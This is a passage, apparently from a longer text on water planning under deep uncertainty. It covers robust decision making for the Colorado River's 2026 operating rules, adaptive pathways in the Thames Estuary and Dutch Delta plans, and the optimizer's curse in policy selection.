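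Stakeholders then put together four portfolios of remedies such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. One focused on reliable supply and another on the environment. A third combined all the options from those two, and the fourth contained only the options they shared. In each simulation, the program added the next most cost-effective option when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set values.

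In the Declining Supply futures, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under the inclusive and reliability portfolios, but these cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio cost less, at $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year, but protected the lake less well. The portfolio of common options limited costs and contained little that anyone objected to, but had less capacity to prevent shortages. RDM showed the states more clearly what each additional degree of protection would cost, but it didn't identify a single best portfolio. The states went ahead first with the options they were least likely to regret.

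None of the portfolios was sufficient in every future. Bloom (2015) extended the analysis and found that the basin would need more radical measures, such as water markets or new technologies, if the probability of the driest group of futures exceeded about 30 per cent. As with the two hydrologists in the previous section, planners need to settle their differences only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure.

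### 1,200 futures for each alternative

The Bureau of Reclamation returned to these methods when the 2007 rules for operating Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the reservoir upstream behind Glen Canyon Dam, were about to expire. In January 2026 it published a draft of the environmental impact statement that US law requires before a major federal decision of this kind. The draft includes an appendix titled *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026). DMDU stands for "decision making under deep uncertainty", the family of methods that includes RDM. The appendix explains that hydrologists expect the Colorado River to become drier but disagree on how much, how fast and with what probability.

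The analysts tested each alternative with 400 flow sequences and three starting levels for the reservoirs, or 1,200 futures in total, each running from 2027 to 2060. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *CRSS Initial Conditions* (2026), the low and middle starting levels were close to the projections available in November 2025.

The draft measures robustness with a satisficing score, the percentage of futures in which an alternative meets a goal. Each goal specifies a quantity to track, a threshold, the preferred side of that threshold and how often the quantity must be on that side. For instance, Lake Powell must stay above 3,500 feet in every month. Ten feet below that level, the dam can no longer generate electricity, and releases at lower levels may damage its outlets. To set such standards, the Bureau of Reclamation held three to six meetings with specialists for each of the resources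 affected, such as fish, electricity and water deliveries, and carried out more than 100 analyses across 17 of them.

The alternatives differ mainly in how much water leaves Lake Powell and how far Lower Basin users must cut back. Maximum Operational Flexibility, which grew out of a proposal by conservation groups, can impose the largest cuts. Enhanced Coordination spreads cuts across the Lower Basin in proportion to use. Supply Driven sets releases from Lake Powell at 65 per cent of the river's average natural flow over the past three years, and has two versions that divide the cuts differently. Basic Coordination needs no new agreements among water users, and No Action returns to pre-2007 practice.

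The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Resources* (2026) gives these results for the full period:

| Alternative in the draft | Futures with Powell always above 3,500 feet | Driest ten-year flow at which Powell becomes vulnerable (maf a year) | Futures with Mead always above 975 feet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87% | 8.0 | 79% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 82% | 8.9 | 75% |
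| Basic Coordination | 25% | 11.7 | 58% |
| Supply Driven | 24% | 11.9 | 71% or 80% |
| No Action | 20% | 11.9 | 25% |

The flow thresholds in the third column come from a simplified use of PRIM. The analysts gave the algorithm one measure of flow at a time, from the driest single year to the average over all 34 years, because a condition with one number is easier to understand. For each measure and alternative, they tried the value from each of the 1,200 futures as a threshold and chose the one at which about 90 per cent of the futures predicted to succeed did succeed. They then selected the measure that best predicted failure, which for Lake Powell was average flow in the driest ten years.

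Under Supply Driven, Lake Powell was likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river had a ten-year drought with average flow under 11.9 maf a year. The driest decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 maf. The Bureau of Reclamation concluded that the alternative could reasonably be expected to fail unless the future was wetter than the recent past. The finding mattered because all seven states had been considering the idea behind Supply Driven in 2025, according to the Bureau's *Description of Alternatives* (2026). They moved away from it after the draft came out, although the modelling may not have been the reason.

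At Lake Mead, by contrast, Supply Driven did about as well as the two alternatives that best protected Lake Powell, and one of its versions had the highest score of all. A plan can be robust for one reservoir and fragile for another, so anyone who calls a plan robust has to say for what purpose. Even a small change in the standard can change which plan does better. Maximum Operational Flexibility scored higher than Enhanced Coordination at keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet at all times, but lower, by 78 per cent to 85, at keeping it above 3,525 feet in at least nine months out of ten.

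The agency did part of the revision in public, through a website it ran from late 2023 where anyone could design a strategy, test it in simulated futures and see what made it fail. By March 2026 people had entered more than 500 strategies, according to the Bureau of Reclamation. Their experiments helped shape the reductions and releases in Maximum Operational Flexibility, one of the two most robust alternatives for Lake Powell.

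### What changed in July 2026

The agency published its final statement in July 2026, and the government adopted new operating rules in August. The seven states had still not agreed on a long-term plan, so the agency added its own Preferred Alternative, a ten-year framework that limits what the rules may contain and leaves the details to be settled about every two years. Because a simulation needs specific rules, the analysts modelled a representative version of the framework.

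In the summary of the final statement, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the results are based on 400 futures. The scores cover 2027 to 2039, and the flow thresholds apply to the average for 2027 to 2036:

| Alternative in the final statement | Futures with Powell always above 3,500 feet | Average flow for 2027–2036 at which Powell becomes vulnerable (maf a year) | Futures with Mead always above 975 feet |
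|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 8.1 | 77% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 9.3 | 74% |
| Preferred (representative version) | 58% | 10.1 | 72% |
| Supply Driven | 35% | 12.5 | 69% or 81% |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 11.9 | 62% |
| No Action | 4% | 19.6 | 32% |

The threshold for Supply Driven was 11.9 maf in the draft, where it referred to the driest decade before 2060. In the final version it is 12.5 maf and refers to average flow over the next ten years, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The newer result is the more immediate warning, since ten-year averages of 12.5 maf or less have occurred seven times since 2000. The threshold for No Action is so high that every ten-year period since 1906 has been drier.

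The main conclusion for Lake Powell stayed the same when the method changed. Maximum Operational Flexibility and Enhanced Coordination remained well ahead, and No Action remained last. Supply Driven and Basic Coordination, which were only one percentage point apart in the draft, changed places. That is a good reason not to give much weight to small differences between scores.

The agency did not prefer the alternative with the highest score. Maximum Operational Flexibility can cut deliveries by up to 4.0 maf a year, including assumed cuts to Mexico. Normal deliveries are 7.5 maf a year to the Lower Basin states and 1.5 maf to Mexico. In futures about as dry as the worst decade on record, the representative Preferred Alternative protected both reservoirs nearly as well as the most protective alternatives, but its average cuts were closer to those under Supply Driven. The agency accepted less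 protection in even drier futures in return for smaller cuts, a tradeoff that river users could reasonably weigh differently.

No alternative performed well under all conditions. When flow averaged less than 10 million acre-feet a year, even the three alternatives that relied on the largest cuts left Lake Mead below 975 feet in at least about half of all months. A rule can only divide the water that is available, and an alternative can score high on robustness simply because the others do worse.

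### Counting futures and equal odds

Critics of these scores say that they bring probabilities back in without admitting it. The satisficing score of a policy a over N futures is

R(a) = [m(a, s₁) + m(a, s₂) + … + m(a, s_N)] / N

where m(a, s) is 1 if the policy meets the goal in future s and 0 if it doesn't. This is the expected-value formula from the previous section, with a utility of either 1 or 0 and a probability of 1/N for every future. On this view, an analyst who counts futures has assumed that they are all equally likely, which is a strange thing to believe about a set designed to include extremes.

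The Bureau of Reclamation replies that the scores rank the alternatives and do not forecast success or failure. A score of 24 per cent can't mean that Lake Powell has a 24 per cent chance of staying above 3,500 feet, because the score depends heavily on which futures the analysts included. If 24 per cent of all futures succeeded, and about 90 per cent of the futures without a decade drier than 11.9 maf succeeded, then roughly three-quarters of the futures must have contained such a decade. Adding several hundred wet sequences would have raised the score without changing the plan or the river.

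This reply works well when one policy succeeds in nearly every future where another does, and in some where the other fails. For example, the Maximum Operational Flexibility policy could keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet through much drier decades than the Supply Driven policy could. Including more wet futures would narrow the gap between their scores, and including more dry ones might lower both scores, but their ranking probably wouldn't change.

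The case for robust decision making is less convincing when policies fail in different futures. Suppose the water district counts a rule as acceptable if its regret is no more than $10 million. Full delivery passes if flows stay as recorded or are drier, and the hedged rule passes if flows are drier or severely dry, so each passes in two of the three futures. If the analysts add a second severely dry future like the first, the hedged rule passes in three futures and full delivery in two. If they instead add a second future with flows as recorded, the counts are reversed. In such cases, the analysts' choice of futures decides the ranking just as a choice of probabilities would.

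Testing more futures doesn't correct a biased mix if the extra ones come from the same mix. Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, tested policies for Lake Mead in 500 futures and examined how few were needed to rank the policies in nearly the same order. Using fewer futures can save a lot of computing time, but a smaller sample that reproduces the full set's ranking also reproduces any bias in it. A better check for bias would be to repeat the ranking with different proportions of wet and dry futures and see whether the leading policy changes.

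The flow thresholds are easier to defend than the scores because people can accept that Supply Driven does poorly below about 11.9 maf whether or not they expect a severe drought. The Bureau of Reclamation says such results also depend less on the assumed starting levels. The thresholds still depend partly on the sample, because the analysts measured the 90 per cent accuracy of each one by counting futures.

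People also have to judge probabilities when they decide what to do about a threshold. Saying that an alternative will probably fail unless conditions improve on the recent past involves judging how likely that improvement is. RDM makes this judgement smaller and easier to see. The parties can concentrate on whether the river's flow over the next decade will average less than 10.1 maf a year, the level at which the representative Preferred Alternative becomes vulnerable at Lake Powell, instead of putting odds on hundreds of futures. The Bureau of Reclamation considered this reasonably unlikely, since such a decade would be about 15 per cent drier than any on record up to 2025. It also estimated that 2017 to 2026 would set a new record low of about 11.5 maf a year.

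## The case for adaptive pathways

Planners who disagree about how likely a dry decade is may still agree on what to do if one begins. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes a planning method based on this idea, in which planners form a strategic vision of the future, commit only to short-term actions, and set up a framework to guide later ones. The first choice then only has to work for now and leave good options open for later, rather than be right for a century.

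An adaptive pathways plan consists of sequences of actions, with stated conditions for moving from one to the next. It can build directly on robust decision making (RDM). *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) concluded that the two methods complement each other, because RDM finds the conditions under which a plan fails and pathways offer a way to respond as those conditions approach.

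### Drawing the map

Suppose a city water utility with one reservoir is planning its supply up to 2080. The planners first set an objective, such as meeting household demand without rationing in 99 months out of 100. They then list measures that could help: repairing leaks, building a wastewater recycling plant, and building a desalination plant.

Next they look for each measure's adaptation tipping point, the condition beyond which it no longer meets the objective. They simulate the reservoir with less and less inflow until rationing becomes too frequent. This gives them a level of inflow rather than a date, so people who disagree about how fast the climate is changing can still accept the result.

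The dates come afterwards, as a range. If average inflow falls by one percentage point a year from 2030, the present system will reach its limit in 2035. If it falls by a quarter of a point a year, the system will last until 2050. The same calculation for the other measures gives this table:

| Measure | Largest fall in inflow it can handle | When the limit may arrive | Years to build | Cost ($ million) |
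|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Present system | 5% | 2035 to 2050 | – | – |
| Leak repair | 15% | 2045 to 2090 | 3 | 40 |
| Recycling plant | 25% | 2055 to after 2100 | 8 | 150 |
| Desalination plant | 50% | 2080 to after 2100 | 10 | 300 |

To keep the example simple, each limit doesn't depend on what the utility has already built. The ten years for desalination is a cautious figure. *The Battle of the Water Futures* (Zanutto, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a planning competition set in an imaginary Dutch water grid, gives five years as the confident estimate for such a plant and ten if there are delays.

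The planners can now draw the measures as lines on a diagram like a metro map. Each line runs from left to right as inflow falls and stops at the measure's tipping point. The utility has to switch to another line before its current one stops. It can switch from leak repair to recycling and later to desalination, or go straight from leak repair to desalination. It can also build the desalination plant at once and skip the other measures.

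The utility must make each decision early enough to allow time for construction. If leak repair might reach its limit in 2045 and a desalination plant takes ten years to build, the utility must be ready to order the plant in 2035.

The planners can then compare what each route would cost up to 2080 (in millions of dollars, ignoring interest and running costs) if inflow falls by a quarter of a point, half a point or a full point a year:

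| Route | Slow decline | Medium decline | Fast decline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leak repair, then recycling, then desalination, as needed | 40 | 190 | 490 |
| Leak repair, then desalination, as needed | 40 | 340 | 340 |
| Desalination at once | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Two of the routes begin with leak repair, so the utility can start there and choose between them later. If it then takes the cheaper continuation, it will spend $40 million, $190 million or $340 million, depending on which future occurs. Its greatest regret is $40 million, the amount it would have saved in the fast decline by building the desalination plant at once. Committing now could lead to a regret of $190 million on the first route, $150 million on the second, or $260 million with immediate desalination. The utility can make this comparison without assigning probabilities to the three futures.

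But the calculation assumes that the utility can tell the futures apart in time. By 2035, inflow would be down 5 per cent in the fast decline and 2.5 per cent in the medium one, and a few wet years could easily hide the difference. The utility would miss the date for ordering the desalination plant if it waited to be sure, but it might build the plant unnecessarily if it reacted to every dry spell.

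The last step is to decide what to monitor and how to respond. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, describe a finished plan as a set of initial actions, long-term options, and signals that show when to carry out an option or revisit a decision. They add that opportunities can have tipping points too. For example, a sharp drop in the price of desalination might make it worth switching pathways early.

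### Agreed responses and calculated ones

The program that Fletcher and colleagues ran for Mombasa also produced conditions for raising a dam, so a pathways plan and a learning optimiser can look alike. But the Mombasa conditions depended on probabilities drawn from climate models, so a different set of models would have changed them. The condition in the utility's plan comes from the objective, because leak repair stops being enough to meet it once inflow has fallen by 15 per cent, regardless of which climate projection is right.

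The people affected also know the planned response in advance. A resident can read that the utility will order a desalination plant if a ten-year average falls below a stated level, object while the plan is still a draft, and later check whether the utility followed it. A learning optimiser may change its response whenever new data change its probability estimates, and although the new response could well be better, nobody would have agreed to it.

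An optimiser, though, can calculate how much an option is worth. The utility's map can't show whether to pay $10 million now to keep a coastal site free, because that depends on how likely the utility is to need the site. An optimiser that learns can also revise its whole plan, while a plan with fixed branches contains only the branches people thought of. Zanutto and colleagues make a similar point about plans that must list every future measure and scenario at the start, and they count periodic re-evaluation as one of the two possible components of an adaptive plan. They also note that nobody has systematically tested the approaches against one another. Studies that favour one approach usually differ in their assumptions as well as their methods.

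Software could run a reservoir day to day and monitor the signals for a change of pathway, while people decide when to switch. So far AI has mostly helped with the first steps of such planning. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to turn plain descriptions of two hypothetical planning problems into working simulation models, with people checking and correcting the output at each stage. The evidence on how pathways work in practice comes from public agencies, mainly in London and the Netherlands, that used no autonomous systems.

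### The Thames Estuary

The Thames Barrier is a row of ten steel gates that can shut the river off from the sea during a storm surge. The Environment Agency, which runs it, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan sets dates for raising flood walls and replacing the barrier, and the agency can move them as conditions change. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), staff compare the estuary with the plan's projections every five years and revise the plan's recommendations every ten.

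The first full review found that the sea had risen by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, as the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reports. The plan had allowed for this. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the measured rise gave no reason to change the date for replacing the barrier. The agency nevertheless moved two other dates, which it lists in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*:

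| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The date for raising the upstream walls moved because of wear on the barrier. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures make the barrier less reliable because they keep engineers from maintaining the gates properly. Higher walls upstream would let the operators leave the gates open during higher tides. The date for choosing a replacement for the barrier moved because the agency wanted more time for planning and approval before construction begins. The agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream walls from 5 years to between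 10 and 15. A longer planning time can bring the date for acting ten years closer even if the tipping point stays the same.

Closures are a useful but ambiguous signal. Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* counts 4 in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s and more than 100 from 2000 to early 2014. In the winter of 2013–14 the number passed the agency's limit of 50 a year for the first time, and the mayor of London called for a review of the city's flood defences, according to Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014). Yet only five of the 43 closures up to 18 February were for tidal floods. In the other 38, operators were keeping the tide out to make room for floodwater coming down the river. The total was therefore mostly the result of a wet winter and would have been a poor measure of sea-level rise.

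Some critics think the approach encourages delay. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke, quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, calls it a "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that Britain took 31 years after the 1953 flood to finish a barrier. The agency replies that it has planned for the higher official scenario of sea-level rise, will reassess the options by 2030, and can have a replacement working by 2070 if it decides by 2040.

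That reply depends on the present barrier lasting until 2070. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than expected. The 2023 update allows 30 years between choosing a replacement and using it, so the choice would need to be made between 2020 and 2030, which means it is either due very soon or already late. The agency might gain some time by closing the gates less often for river floods and raising the upstream walls sooner.

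Cloke's objection therefore has some force. Waiting brings better information but can use up the time needed to act on it. An early commitment can also be cheaper, as the large Mombasa dam usually was without discounting. IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives a cost of at least £20 billion for the new barrier. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* had put the entire plan from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion. That estimate had risen by around 50 per cent since 2012, partly because the defences were deteriorating faster than expected.

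Small early actions can make waiting less risky. Reserving land for a future flood wall costs little compared with buying out the people who would otherwise live there. Greenwich Wire reports that the Environment Agency has already intervened in planning applications close to the barrier.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands has run its National Delta Programme since 2010. It covers flood protection, fresh water and land use, with national "delta decisions" and a preferred strategy for each region. A delta commissioner advises the government on changes.

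The programme has a standing Signal Group of experts from research institutes such as KNMI, the Dutch weather service, and Deltares, which studies water and soil. The group advises the commissioner on developments that could call for a different strategy, such as faster sea-level rise. Its warnings usually lead to more research or a review of the strategy, so in practice the programme relies more on review thresholds than on action thresholds.

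Every six years the programme also re-examines all its main decisions, whether or not anyone has warned of a problem. The Delta Programme's *The approach* describes these evaluations as a check on whether the programme is on schedule or needs to change course. The first appeared in the 2021 programme. The second began in mid-2023, and the commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented it on 7 September 2026.

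He concluded that carrying on as before is not an option. According to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), the climate is changing faster, and with more severe effects, than the programme had expected. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the regional water authority HHNK, describes how the evaluation separates choices that still hold from those that need improvement or adjustment, and identifies where the government should prepare alternatives.

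Several of the recommendations bring work forward or keep room for it:

- Start preparing now to replace the Maeslantkering, the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam.
- Reserve land soon along the rivers, so that engineers can widen them at bottlenecks.
- Change the level of the IJsselmeer in steps so that it can supply more water. Half the country depends on this lake when there is no rain.
- Build large new pumps at IJmuiden, and eventually on the Afsluitdijk, to move surplus water out to sea. IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns* puts the cost at IJmuiden between €1.4 billion and €2.3 billion.

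Verdaas wants the Netherlands to at least double its spending on water, from about 1 per cent of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). He also expects some damage that no spending will prevent. Along parts of the coast, farmers may have to change their crops as the groundwater turns salty.

### How finished works limit the next step

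A map of pathways makes switching between them look easier than it often is. The Maeslantkering closes only when a storm threatens and otherwise lets ships and river water pass freely. Deltaprogramma warns that this open connection could become dangerous as the sea rises and the rivers carry more water, and that it lets salt water in when the rivers are low. But closing the river would be expensive, partly because of the works built to keep it open. Rotterdam's port also depends on access to the sea, and altering the river mouth would have far-reaching consequences for the port's development.

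Path dependence means that earlier choices change the cost of later ones. It can arise even when every step is sensible by itself. Suppose the city utility has built its recycling plant and can either build a desalination plant for $300 million or expand the recycling plant for $120 million and put off desalination for ten years. Expanding costs much less. If the utility makes that choice three times, however, it will have spent $360 million and may still need to desalinate. The delay could be worth the money, but planners who compare only the next step will not see the full cost.

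Flood walls can also encourage people to build on the low ground they protect, much as Melbourne's large reservoir made higher consumption possible. IamExpat reports that the Dutch government is under pressure to reconsider housing projects in low-lying polders, which stay dry only because of dikes and pumps.

A pathways plan can reduce path dependence by keeping later routes physically possible. Deltaprogramma (2026) calls for land along all major Dutch waters to stay available for future dike reinforcement. On the Thames, the Environment Agency originally favoured either upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. After its economic review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become more similar, the agency kept the others open too, including a barrier at Gravesend Reach. The choice was still open after the first decade of work, but pressure to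 replace the barrier earlier may leave less time to compare the options.

### Whether governments keep to the plan

Writing down a future response doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Concerns about Freshwater* (2026), which examined the first phase of the Delta Programme's freshwater measures, from 2015 to 2021. Nearly three-quarters of the measures ran late. The 15 in the main water system took an average of three years longer than planned, and the first phase cost €513 million, 40 per cent over budget. The second phase has also fallen behind schedule.

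The minister had treated these measures as easy, and many were already in preparation before the programme adopted them. A system to measure river flow continuously along the Nederrijn and Lek came four years late. Without good measurements, a government may not know that a tipping point is near. New operating rules for the level of the IJsselmeer took five years longer than planned, and the 2026 evaluation proposes changing that level further.

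On the utility's map, if inflow is falling fast, a desalination plant ordered in 2035 should open just as leak repair stops being enough. A three-year delay of this kind would make the utility miss its objective for three years, even though it had acted on the right signal at the right time.

Existing works can deteriorate in the meantime. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (October 2026) reported that Rijkswaterstaat, the agency responsible for the storm surge barriers, had rated their condition "moderate" for the first time and that maintenance was behind schedule. A barrier in poor condition may reach its tipping point before the sea rises to the level planners used to set their dates.

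The Court of Audit also found that measures often ran to schedule when the minister paid part of the cost and the regional authorities joined the planning early. Public agreement alone is a weak commitment, but funding and shared responsibility seem to strengthen it.

Scheduled reviews have happened more reliably than construction. The Environment Agency completed its ten-year monitoring review in 2021 and added a summary of the 15-year review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) in August 2026. At the first full revision, it moved the date for the upstream walls by 15 years. At Lake Mendocino, where no such cycle required a review, the flood schedules stayed the same for 66 years.

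Neither plan has yet switched from one mapped route to another in response to a signal agreed in advance. London has changed its timetable, and its choice between routes isn't due until 2040. The Dutch evaluation comes closer, since Deltaprogramma (2026) describes it as a fundamental change of course. But it came from a scheduled review rather than a preset trigger, and much of it consists of expanding existing work and preparing for choices that the programme considers unnecessary or impossible to make now. Both plans are less than 20 years old, and their most expensive changes are decades away, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. Still, we don't yet know whether a government will build a multibillion-pound barrier because an earlier government agreed on the signal for it.

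## Whether the probabilities can be trusted

For the water district, hedging has a higher expected benefit than full delivery once the chance of a severe drought passes about 17 per cent. The table shows each rule's expected benefit, in millions of dollars a year, above and below that threshold. The probabilities of the other two futures stay in the analysts' original ratio of 7 to 2.

| Release rule | Severe drought 5% | 10% | 17.4% | 30% |
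|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full delivery | 88.7 | 84.0 | 77.1 | 65.3 |
| Hedged | 81.1 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Austere | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.1 | 58.5 |

Without a severe drought, full delivery averages 93.3 and the hedged rule averages 82.8. If q is the probability of a severe drought, the two rules have the same expected value when 93.3(1 − q) = 82.8(1 − q) + 50q, so q is about 0.174.

A district that estimates the chance at 10 per cent when it is really 30 per cent will choose full delivery and lose an average of $7.6 million a year compared with hedging. If it estimates 30 per cent when the chance is really 5 per cent, it will hedge and lose an average of $7.5 million a year compared with full delivery. Errors hardly matter when the true chance is close to the break-even point, because the two rules are then worth about the same.

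River records are usually too short to show whether the true chance of a severe drought is above or below 17 per cent. If a severe drought means a very dry decade, a century of measurements contains only ten cases. The probability of exactly one such decade in the record is 0.39 if the true chance is 10 per cent and 0.19 if it is 25 per cent. That record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure, and even this comparison assumes that the climate of the past century will continue.

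### The optimizer's curse

Errors in estimates do more harm when someone picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose two release rules are both worth $80 million a year. The analysts' estimate for each is equally likely to be $5 million too high or $5 million too low, so neither estimate is biased. Both come out low a quarter of the time. In the other three-quarters, at least one comes out at $85 million, and the district picks it. The chosen rule's estimate averages $82.5 million, $2.5 million too high. With three such rules it averages $83.75 million, and with ten it is almost always $85 million.

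The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They proved that it doesn't depend on the details of the example. Write v for a rule's true value and e for its unbiased estimate, and let c be the rule with the highest estimate and b the rule that is really best. Then

e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because no rule is worth more than b, and the second because no rule has a higher estimate than c. The last term averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased, so the first term, the decision-maker's disappointment, must average zero or more.

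*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces figures for options of equal value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 4.9 for a million options. If an AI system searched a million equally good policies and its estimates had a standard deviation of $5 million, the policy it chose would look about $24 million better than it was.

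Real searches should do better than this, because policies tested in the same simulated futures share many of their errors. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, picking the highest adds no more bias, though every estimate is still too high. Real policies also differ in value, which makes the best one easier to find, but this helps less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) fixed an error in their simulation of three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart. The correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, and the decision-maker picked the best option only 73 per cent of the time.

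If all the estimates are equally noisy, the optimizer's curse inflates the estimated value of the chosen policy but doesn't make it a bad choice. The choice itself suffers when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because a large search tends to find policies with large errors in their favour. For instance, a program could find a release rule that exploits a flaw in how the simulator handles evaporation. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a similar result from AI systems that generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest on an imperfect measure of quality. As the number of answers grows, the score of the chosen answer keeps rising, but its true quality peaks and then falls.

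*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the curse to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits the quirks of its training data and does worse on new data. The usual check is to test the chosen policy on data the search didn't use, as Taylor and colleagues did for their California reservoirs by leaving out one year at a time. This can show whether a policy did well because of luck in the sample, but it can't reveal errors in the climate model if the test futures come from that same model.

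### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically, by combining it with what the analysts believed before the study. With normal distributions, the corrected value is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. The noisier the estimate, the further the correction pulls it back towards the prior mean.

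For example, one new rule for the district has an estimated benefit of $90 million with a standard error of $20 million, and another has an estimate of $85 million with a standard error of $5 million. The analysts had expected rules of this kind to be worth $75 million on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. The first estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and falls to $78 million, while the second gets a weight of 0.8 and falls to $83 million. The district should prefer the second rule, although its original estimate was lower.

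If the prior and the error sizes are right, this correction removes the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply those distributions. If the analysts had started with a standard deviation of 40 instead of 10, the corrected values would have been $87 million and $84.8 million, and the first rule would have won. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper on online experiments at Meta, that Bayesian analysis is arguably most sensitive to the prior when people select the winner from many options.

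Analysts can estimate the prior from the spread of results across all the options, an approach called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used it, as did a separate paper published a year later. The approach works best when there are many comparable options, but it can't detect an error they all share, such as a simulation that overstates a river's flow. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best method also depends on whether the goal is to correct the estimate for the chosen option or to minimise regret.

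Ben-Haim prefers to do without the prior. He asks how many times its usual error an estimate could be off by before the rule failed to meet a required standard. If the district needs $70 million, the first rule can tolerate (90 − 70)/20, or 1 times its usual error, and the second can tolerate (85 − 70)/5, or 3 times. The second rule is more robust for any requirement below about $83 million, and the first is more robust above that. The method still requires a judgement about the usual size of the errors.

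Robustness scores are also subject to the optimiser's curse. *Applying DMDU to the Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* (Zeff, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes a Colorado River planning website that offered hundreds of strategies generated by an optimisation program. Anyone who picked the highest-scoring strategy should expect its score to fall somewhat when it is tested on a new set of futures.

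### The odds given for the Colorado in 2007

Before adopting the 2007 rules, the Bureau of Reclamation published the chances of several bad outcomes under them. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages and Coordinated Operations* (2007) includes these figures for the alternative the agency preferred:

| Outcome | Chance given in 2007 |
|---|---:|
| Lake Powell below 3,560 feet in 2016 | About 5% |
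| Lake Powell below 3,490 feet, too low to generate power | 3% or less |
| Lake Mead below 1,050 feet in 2016 | About 15–17% |
| Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | 0–2% |
| Shortages of at least 400,000 acre-feet for two or more years | 10–30% |

The agency calculated the probabilities by running its reservoir model 100 times with natural flows from 1906 to 2005. Each run started in a different year of the record and followed the real sequence from there, returning to 1906 after 2005. The probability of an event was the percentage of runs in which it happened.

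The two forecasts for 2016 look reasonable. In August of that year the agency expected Lake Mead to end the year at about 1,079 feet and Lake Powell at about 3,606, well above the levels in the table. The decline became clearer later. The government declared the first shortage in August 2021, with Lake Mead just under 1,072 feet. Under the 2007 rules alone, the shortage required the smallest of three cuts, 333,000 acre-feet. *Hydrology and Uncertainty in the Colorado River Basin*, a presentation by one of the agency's hydrologists (Prairie, 2021), gives Lake Powell's level that September as 3,547 feet. By August 2026, when the government replaced the rules, both reservoirs were at record lows.

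This doesn't by itself show that the 2007 percentages were wrong, since events with a 5 per cent chance do happen. The 19 years of reservoir levels also aren't 19 separate tests, because one long drought lowers the level in every year that follows.

The river's flow is a better test of the method. None of the 100 runs contained a decade as dry as 2012 to 2021, because the river had not yet had one. The simulated probability of such a decade was therefore zero, yet it began within five years of the study. Prairie points out that rain and snowfall from 2000 to 2019 were not unusual for a period of that length, but that the basin warmed by 2.4°F between 1979 and 2018. Resampling old flows leaves out most of the effect of that warming.

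The Bureau of Reclamation knew about this danger and cited a National Research Council report from early 2007, which concluded that most of the evidence pointed to lower flows and worse droughts in a warmer basin. It also ran separate tests with flows reconstructed from tree rings back to the year 762, which include worse droughts than the modern record. But it couldn't project the effect of warming precisely enough for its model, so it based the main odds on the historical record and made the rules temporary, partly so that people could revise them with more experience.

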